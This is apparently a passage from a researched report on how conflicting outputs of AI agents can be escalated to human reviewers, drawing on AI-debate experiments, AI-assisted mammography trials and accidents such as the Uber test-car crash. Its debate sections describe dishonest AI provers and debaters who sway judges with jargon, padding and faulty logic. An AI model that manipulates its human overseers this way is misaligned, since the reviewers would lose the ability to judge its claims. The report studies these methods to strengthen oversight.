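The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. In the factoring example, it can give both statements a low probability, and the dishonest prover can't show that either probability is unreasonable. An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

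But the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many claims slightly. An honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent facts to all be true. If each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of 82%, but at 95% each it falls to 36%. An argument that needs any 15 of the 20 facts would hardly be affected. An insurer that used this method should treat a prover's defeat as a reason for a full review, not as proof that the prover was wrong.

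The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since developed a protocol for problems with stable arguments, and prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do better. These results concern idealised judges, so experiments are needed to measure how well real people do.

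### How well people judge debates

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. An employee who approves or rejects one agent's recommendation is in a similar position to a consultancy judge.

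Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges on little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In other versions, the judge questioned a single consultant or answered a question on a related topic after the debate. They also used AI models as judges.

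| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No (p = 1.0) |
| People, debate followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No (p = 1.0) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
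| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

Debate improved people's judgments, but their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain might have occurred even if the debate had only made them less sure of their first answers. The data don't support Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit carried over to related topics, because the result was not significantly better than chance.

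The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but made the much smaller Gemma model worse. GPT-5.2 was also far more accurate than the human judges, even before it read a debate, probably because it already knew many of the facts. For questions like these, asking another model would be better than asking a member of the public.

These judges were wrong 42.4% of the time after a debate. If an insurer's reviewers were wrong as often, reviewing an evenly disputed claim would save (0.50 − 0.424) × 500 = 38, compared with 250 for a perfect reviewer. Experienced claims handlers should do better than people recruited online to judge unfamiliar topics, but a company would need to measure this.

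Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Across two groups of judges who had read debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An insurer could send the less confident verdicts to a second reviewer. Combining several judges' verdicts also helped. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Accuracy did not improve further when the judges discussed the case afterwards.

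### Persuasive style and sincere mistakes

Debaters can influence a judge through style as well as evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in one of four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which styles worked.

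The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments may have less effect. But the debaters weren't trained to exploit human judges, and such training could make the problem worse.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier. A workflow can avoid the problem by having both agents write their statements at the same time and varying which one the reviewer sees first.

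Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may have been better judges anyway, but asking reviewers to name the document that decided the case would be easy to test.

These experiments also differ from a workflow in which an agent makes an honest mistake, such as overlooking corrosion in a plumber's invoice and recommending payment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 145 moral and other subjective questions, with another model as the judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own earlier answers. If this also holds for factual disputes, a mistaken agent may argue as convincingly as a correct one, and the reviewer won't benefit from the supposed disadvantage of lying.

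### Agents that narrow the dispute together

Two agents can work together instead of competing to find the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with pairs of AI consultants and weaker AI judges. In each turn, each consultant reads the other's argument, identifies a crux, and decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a final answer.

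The test used 620 disputes over difficult exam questions. In each dispute, exactly one consultant started with the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, no interaction | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
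| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the better consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat adversarial debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate was a weak comparison because it did no better than choosing between the two consultants at random. Following the better consultant would have been more accurate than either method, if a company knew which one that was. Stronger judges did about 3 to 4 points better with debate than with collaboration.

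The experiment provides little evidence on whether a judge can settle the crux of a disagreement, because the consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the wrong results were therefore "agreement traps", in which the consultant that had been right gave in to the one that was wrong. A workflow that sends only unresolved disputes to a human would miss these errors.

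A safer version would let the agents agree only on the question and leave the answer to the reviewer. In the kitchen floor claim, they could agree to ask whether the corrosion noted in the plumber's invoice was on the pipe that burst. Before the reviewer looks, both agents commit to recommending refusal if it was and payment if it wasn't. The reviewer's answer then decides the claim, and neither agent has to persuade the other.

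### Which conflicts a person can settle this way

A dispute is easiest to reduce to a single step when the conclusion depends on a chain of steps and one false step is enough to invalidate it. Calculations, computer code and policy conditions often have this form. Other disputes have no single deciding step.

| Dispute | Question for the reviewer | Does the answer settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two repair totals differ | Does this invoice say 180 or 810? | Yes |
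| Corrosion may rule out a claim | Was it on the pipe that burst? | Yes, if both agents have agreed what follows |
| Several weak clues suggest a slow leak | How strong are the clues together? | Only if the reviewer weighs all of them |
| A strict deadline conflicts with fairness | Which comes first? | Only if the reviewer has the authority to decide |

To handle weak clues, Irving and colleagues suggest having one agent summarise all the evidence and state its confidence in each part, while the other challenges anything overstated. They acknowledge that this may not work when the clues combine in complicated ways. If the agents can't find a question whose answer would change either recommendation, the reviewer needs the full file.

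Short cases don't take a human judge long. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for a session expected to take 15 minutes, including instructions, a practice round and questionnaires. The debates in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had at most 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Checking one line of an invoice could be even faster.

Asking reviewers a narrow question instead of giving them the full file saves money only if they remain accurate. If it cuts the cost of a review from 12 to 4 and each error costs 500, the saving of 8 disappears once the error rate rises by 8/500, or 1.6 percentage points. An insurer could measure the change in error rate by giving some reviewers the full file and others only the narrow question for the same past disputes.

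Narrowing also hides errors that both agents share, because the judge tends to accept whatever neither side challenges. If both agents have misread the policy's start date, they may argue at length about corrosion even though the policy wasn't in force when the pipe burst. When more than two answers are possible, both recommendations can also be wrong, as when the agents propose payouts of 1,200 and 1,500 but the policy allows 900. The tests of collaborative resolution don't show how often this happens, because they excluded disputes in which neither consultant was right at the start.

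The reviewer therefore needs to be able to reject both sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an AI judge marks each debater separately as correct or incorrect, and in one programming problem it rejected both with 70% confidence. A form for human reviewers could offer the same choice and list the facts that both agents rely on, with a link to each one's source document. A reviewer who notices a wrong date can then stop the claim without settling the argument about the pipe.

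## What human reviewers do with conflicting outputs

Breast screening programmes and testing companies used disagreement to trigger human review long before workflows of language-model agents existed. In screening, some of the reviewers' decisions can be checked against later diagnoses.

### Two readers and a discussion

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists look at each mammogram without knowing each other's verdict. In Sweden, if both consider it normal, the woman gets a negative result. If either marks it as abnormal, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more tests.

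*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital that added an AI program as a third reader for 55,581 women. Any of the three readers could send a case to discussion. The radiologists didn't know the AI's result when they first read the images, but those in the discussion could see its score and an outline of each suspicious area. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

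| Readers | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI led to 21% more discussions, but slightly fewer recalls and 11 more cancers found. For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the extra discussions would take up only about 8% of the time saved.

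The results for the AI alone are less certain than they look, because the radiologists in the discussion also knew what two colleagues had concluded. In a programme where only the AI read the images first, the radiologists would not have that information and might recall more women or miss more cancers.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British screening centres. The researchers replaced the second reader's verdict with that of a Google program and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the cases that then needed a final decision, a step called arbitration. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other, which also arbitrates cases that both readers flag, it rose from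 11.3% to 13.8%. The researchers estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%.

A program can also decide which cases get a second reader. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, an AI program scored the mammograms of half the women on a scale of 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one radiologist read the rest. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include cancers that every reader missed, which disagreement between readers can't reveal. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The trial showed that the AI arrangement was no worse, a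 weaker conclusion than AusDoc's headline suggests.

### Cases that only the AI flagged

In ScreenTrustCAD, what happened to a case depended heavily on which readers had flagged it as abnormal. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted 5,489 discussed cases by which readers had flagged them.

| Flagged by | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
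|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The radiologists in the discussion recalled a woman three times as often when a colleague had flagged her case as when only the AI had. They also gave more weight to two colleagues than to one colleague and the AI, although the second pairing found far more cancers. The researchers suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flag. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers also accept another possible explanation, that the AI may flag signs less obvious to a radiologist.

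The last column exaggerates the case for trusting the AI more. If the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag, a larger share of the few women they recalled would have cancer. A fairer measure is the share of all flagged cases in which cancer was found, which was 1.0% for those flagged by the AI alone and 0.5% for those flagged by one radiologist alone. The AI's rate is still higher, but nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed cases were cancers.

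A German trial suggests that recalling more of these women might not have helped much. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI program to double reading for 15,356 women. The AI alone flagged 861 cases for discussion, and the radiologists recalled 149 of them (17%), nearly four times the share in Stockholm. They found 10 cancers, or 1.2% of the flagged cases, which is close to Stockholm's 1.0%. The comparison is rough, though, because the German trial found only 10 cancers and used different software.

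Warren and colleagues had more than three years of follow-up, so they could check whether the dismissals were correct. Doctors eventually diagnosed 371 cancers that the original screening had not found. One human reader and the AI together flagged 124 of these cases, compared with 51 for two human readers. After arbitration, only 31 of the 124 and 21 of the 51 were still marked for recall. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

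But the arbitrators had good reasons to be sceptical. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and on 2,307 who didn't. If they had recalled all 2,400, about 4% would have had cancer, compared with about 20% of the women they did recall. They could also compare the images with a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use.

The AI had often given the right verdict for the wrong reason. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked only other places. A reviewer who checked only the places the AI marked would have missed the cancer. An insurance AI agent that correctly answers "refuse" but cites an irrelevant line of the invoice creates the same problem, so it is worth checking an agent's evidence as well as its verdicts before relying on it to alert reviewers.

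### When a person and a program score the same essay

On the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, a trained rater scores each essay on a six-point scale, and a program called e-rater scores it too. If the two scores are close, the final score is their average. If they aren't, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

Suppose the first rater gives an essay 3 and the program gives it 5. A second rater gives it 4, so the final score is 3.5. The program's score triggers the review but isn't included in the final score. In Stockholm, by contrast, the AI's flag remained part of the discussion, and the radiologists decided how much weight to give it.

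The GRE rule is simple to audit and prevents the program from outvoting a person. But it discards the program's score even when that score is the better one. In the example, the median of all three scores would be 4, but the first rater's low score pulls the result down to 3.5. The rule also does not catch mistakes that the rater and the program share, such as giving too much credit for length, because their agreement ends the process.

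An insurer could use this rule for damage estimates: if an agent and a claims handler propose similar amounts, the company pays the average, and otherwise a second handler makes an estimate. The rule would work less well for deciding whether a policy exclusion applies, because a partial payment is rarely a sensible compromise between paying a claim and refusing it.

### What the reviewer should see

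Reviewers may rely less on a machine's suggestion if they reach their own verdict first. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes a "safety net" that works this way. If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, the program shows an alert and marks the area. The radiologist then has to accept or reject the alert.

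In 260,739 examinations with AI support at German screening sites, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Stockholm's rate was one for every 99 AI-only flags, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The German safety net applied only to the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, and the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same cancers. Radiologists don't seem to have dismissed the alerts by reflex, since they spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered the safety net, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI left unclassified.

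For the kitchen floor claim, a similar screen would first show the reviewer the claim form, the policy and the plumber's invoice. After the reviewer gave a verdict, it would show that agents A and B recommend payment and C recommends refusal. Seeing the two-to-one vote first might sway the reviewer, just as the colleagues' verdicts seem to have swayed the Stockholm radiologists. This order takes more time, because the reviewer has to read the file before knowing what the dispute is about, so it makes most sense for expensive or irreversible decisions.

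Showing reviewers both positions is usually better than showing them one recommendation. In the debate experiments, people's judgments improved after they read both sides, but not after they questioned a single consultant. A single recommendation also hides the agents' disagreement.

When there are several possible answers, the reviewer can receive a list. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared three groups of people in a preregistered experiment. One group had no help, another saw a fixed number of the model's top answers, and the third saw a conformal prediction set, which is longer when the model is less certain. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets. The varying length probably helps by showing the reviewer which cases are hard.

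A list still leaves out the probabilities, which a reviewer could use. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use such a set is underdefined. In the earlier example, a panel gave "pay" a probability of 80% and "refuse" 20%, and both answers stayed in the set. Suppose the reviewer phones the plumber and learns something that is three times as likely if the claim is invalid as if it is valid. The odds of 4 to 1 in favour of paying fall to 4 to 3, so paying is still the better choice.

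If the panel had given "pay" only 60%, the set would have been the same, but the odds would have gone from 3 to 2 in favour of paying to 2 to 1 against. A reviewer who sees only the set cannot tell these cases apart. Showing the probabilities as well is therefore useful, provided the company has checked them against past cases.

### Deference, dismissal and fatigue

Reviewers may tend to accept a program's suggestion without enough checking (automation bias) or to reject it because it came from a program (algorithm aversion). *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* lists both risks.

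The Stockholm results look more like aversion, but radiologists can also defer too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists category ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. These radiologists saw the suggestion while making their own assessment, whereas those in Stockholm knew that two colleagues disagreed with the AI. This may be why radiologists deferred to the AI in one setting and dismissed it in the other.

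False alarms make it harder to stay attentive. In Warren and colleagues' study, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases involved women without cancer. Most of the readers who answered a survey afterwards said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and more than half complained that it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits).

A reviewer who meets few real errors can also look accurate without doing any work. Someone who dismissed all 1,886 AI-only flags in Stockholm without opening the images would have missed all 19 known cancers, but going by the known diagnoses, 99% of their decisions would have been right. At 20 such cases a week, a reviewer would see a known cancer about once every five weeks. A manager should therefore measure how many of the real errors a reviewer catches, not how many decisions are right.

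Real errors are rare, so the manager can plant past cases with known answers in the queue. If a reviewer normally catches 80% of errors, the chance of missing 10 or more of 20 planted errors is about 0.3%. A reviewer who approves everything would miss them all. The planted cases should include some where the automated recommendation is wrong and some where a lone objection is wrong. Otherwise, reviewers may simply learn to disagree.

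Approval rates and reading times are weaker evidence of rubber-stamping. A reviewer may approve 98% of cases because 98% are sound. In the German study, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over mammograms that the AI had labelled normal, and most of those were normal. A quick approval is more suspicious if the reviewer never opened the document the agents disagreed about.

Sending reviewers fewer false alarms may help more than telling them to concentrate. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a programme in which extra reviewers checked cases that an AI had flagged. The AI flagged 11.2% of cases in an extended pilot. Before full use, the programme raised the flagging threshold to match the site's capacity, and the share fell to 7.4%. Over the whole project, the extra reviews found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. A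 higher threshold can hide real errors, so random audits should include the cases that no longer reach reviewers.

### When reviewers disagree with each other

Some conflicts have no answer that competent people agree on. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined human ratings from three software benchmarks. In one, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to code, described the change on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases, and their scores differed by at least two points in 45%. When three people rated summaries of code from 1 to 5, they all gave the same score in 30% to 64% of cases, depending on which quality they rated and the programming language.

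These were quality ratings, and people would probably agree more often on a factual question, such as whether a figure on an invoice is 180 or 810. But many escalated conflicts also depend on judgment, and a single reviewer's verdict can make them look more settled than they are. The company may then use that verdict as the "right answer" when it evaluates its agents, and penalise an agent for a view that another reviewer would have shared.

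A company can check how reliable its reviewers are by having two people separately review a sample of disputed cases. On a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree on 30% of cases, their average error rate is at least 15%. At the insurer's prices, the cost rule would then justify a review only if the automated decision had at least a 17.4% chance of being wrong. If the question has no right answer, the disagreement instead means the company needs a clearer policy.

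Comparisons between people and AI on disputed cases can also mislead. On the code summaries that divided human raters most, GPT-4-turbo seemed to agree with the panel's combined score far better than the raters agreed with one another. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place and chose the disputed summaries using only the other two raters' scores, that rater appeared to have a similar advantage. If cases are chosen because certain people disagree on them, those people will look inconsistent, and anyone left out of the selection will look better by comparison. An insurer that wants to know whether an agent could replace its reviewers should choose the test cases without looking at those reviewers' scores.

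### Running the queue

Someone also has to decide how cases queue for review and what happens if no reviewer is free. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, for example, sorts agents' actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. An automated filter removes outputs that violate policy before a person sees them.

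AWS recommends that its customers include in each request for approval a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the agent's past actions. It offers no data on whether this reduces errors, and its advice covers only a single agent's proposed action. When agents conflict, the request should also include every agent's output, the documents each had read, and the exact point on which they differ. The automated filter needs care too, because removing one agent's output may also remove the conflict.

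AWS recommends a time limit on each request, after which the case goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The limit should depend on the harm from waiting. An insurer might allow two days for a disputed payment but only an hour for a decision about an ongoing water leak.

Time limits can hide a shortage of reviewers. Suppose 30 disputed claims arrive each day and reviewers can handle 25, oldest first. The backlog grows by five a day and after 10 working days reaches 50, or two days' work. If the limit is two days, about five claims a day will then expire, and one disputed claim in six will get the default outcome. Reviewers would be as busy as before, so the company would notice only if it counted the expired claims. AWS advises monitoring the length of the queue, but in this example the queue stops growing at 50 because expired claims leave it.

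When the queue is too long, the company can hire reviewers, raise the threshold for escalation or stop the agents from taking on new cases. Any of these is better than letting the oldest claims expire, because a claim's age is a poor predictor of how much a review would save.

AWS also recommends logging the reviewer's identity, their reasons and the time of each decision. For conflicts, the log should also record:

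- the reviewer's own verdict, if they gave one before seeing the agents' answers
- which outputs and documents the reviewer opened
- whether the reviewer chose one side, rejected both or asked for more information
- whether a person decided the case or the time limit expired
- any later appeal, correction or audit result

An expired request should never appear in the log as an approval. Otherwise, someone investigating a wrong payment will believe that a person considered the conflict when nobody did.

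## Accidents and outages in which automated systems conflicted

The best-documented conflicts between automated systems involve sensors and ordinary software, not language models. Investigators have reconstructed some of them to the second. The records of these conflicts show what conflicted, where the conflict was visible, how the system responded, and whether a person could have reviewed it in time.

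### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two copies of a program that were updating the same address records.

The records belong to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, ran independently in separate locations so that updates would continue if one copy failed. Each copy picked up the latest plan and applied it to one service after another. The conflict developed as follows:

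1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, which was true at that moment.
2. It then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's record and replaced the new plan with its old one, without repeating the check.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted plans much older than its own, including the one that had just come into force.
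5. All of DynamoDB's regional addresses disappeared, and the records ended up in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

The only sign of the conflict was the difference in age between the two plans, and the system did not compare their ages when it wrote them. The last write therefore took effect, although nobody had chosen that rule.

A person could not have stepped in, because the overwriting and the clean-up happened at about the same time. A check at the moment of writing, like the one in STORM, would have rejected the old plan. An insurance workflow could have the same fault if its payout agent confirms that nobody has objected to a claim, waits ten minutes for the bank's system, and then pays. If the fraud agent objects during the wait, the payment still goes out. To prevent this, the workflow has to check for objections and pay in a single step that no other agent can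 interrupt.

Engineers had to repair the damage. They identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. They first had to repair some of their own internal tools, and customers could not open support cases during the outage. If a workflow relies on people to take over when a system fails, their tools and contact channels should not depend on that system.

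The disruption continued after the addresses were restored. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them, and it tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers slowed incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

A second conflict followed that morning. Some new servers went into service before receiving their network settings, so health checks on working equipment alternated between "failing" and "healthy". The automation removed equipment from service after each failure and put it back after each success. Such rapid alternation is a sign of disagreement, and here it pointed to a problem with the checks. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removals, which brought the healthy equipment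 back into service.

People had time to intervene in this case, but 2 hours and 44 minutes is a long time for automation to keep acting on contradictory results. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail. An insurer could similarly cap how many claims its workflow may refuse in an hour before a person looks at them.

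### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the car's software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
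|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

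A single system produced successive, conflicting classifications of the same object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the object was moving across the road. The software also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

To avoid the crash, the software did not need to settle whether the object was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. The car should not have hit any of them, and the object's successive positions showed where it was going. But the software started again each time the classification changed, discarding the earlier positions, which were not in dispute, along with the label. A workflow can make the same mistake if two agents disagree about why a pipe leaked and the workflow drops both reports, including the date of the leak, on which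 they agree.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay was supposed to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph.

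The car recorded the changing classifications, but the operator's screen showed only the route and the car's movement. She was also looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, while her phone streamed a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and too little protection against the complacency that automation encourages.

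An alert about the conflicting classifications would have come late even for an attentive operator. If it had sounded 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label changed to "bicycle" and the car was about 50 metres away, an operator who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled 30 metres before braking. Stopping would then have taken about 22 metres more at the braking rate that police calculated for the car and road. The car would have hit the pedestrian much more slowly, or perhaps missed her because she had walked further. But if labels often change, operators would soon start ignoring an alert that sounded at every change. It would have been better for the software to keep the object's history and slow the car itself.

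### A second braking system, switched off

The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, the two companies explained that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to rank commands from two systems. The designers therefore prevented a conflict by disabling one system in advance, which goes further than comparing two outputs and discarding one.

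Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

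Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. But after the crash, Uber was able to resolve the conflict between the two systems by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on a rule for when each system's braking command takes priority.

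Uber also made its software keep an object's history when the classification changes, and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its missing alert

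Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both had faulty readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft has a sensor for this on each side, but a program called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when the angle is too high, could act on one faulty sensor without comparing it with the other.

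The 737 MAX's cockpit display was supposed to show an alert when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial, which fewer than 20% had. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019) reports that neither of the crashed aircraft had a working alert.

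The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs how this happened. In November 2014, Boeing told its software supplier, Collins, that the alert should not depend on the dial. Collins delivered versions that met this requirement in early 2015. Boeing then reported another fault, that the alert could appear when a sensor was providing no valid data to compare. Collins fixed this by allowing the alert only when the dial was on display. Boeing confirmed in testing that the false alert had gone, and accepted the fix. Nobody at Boeing seems to have realised that aircraft without the dial had lost genuine alerts too.

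Anyone who filters disagreement signals can make this mistake. A filter that removes false alarms looks successful, but a test containing only false alarms cannot show whether it also removes real ones. An insurer that changes its escalation rules should test them with genuine conflicts and confirm that each still reaches a reviewer in every version of the workflow it runs.

Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered passenger service, and decided to postpone the repair until 2020. It prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that described a working alert. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft whose alert did not work. The manual made matters worse, because pilots who believed the alert worked could take the absence of an alert as evidence that the sensors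 agreed.

Sources disagree about how much a working alert would have helped. Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019) argues that pilots' actions, checklists and training depend on other instruments. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, did not consider the alert critical to safety either, but said that it had to work once it was part of the approved design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report, written by Democratic staff and highly critical of Boeing, points to the Lion Air aircraft's flight to Jakarta before flight 610. A working alert could have warned that crew, and then the mechanics, that a sensor might be faulty.

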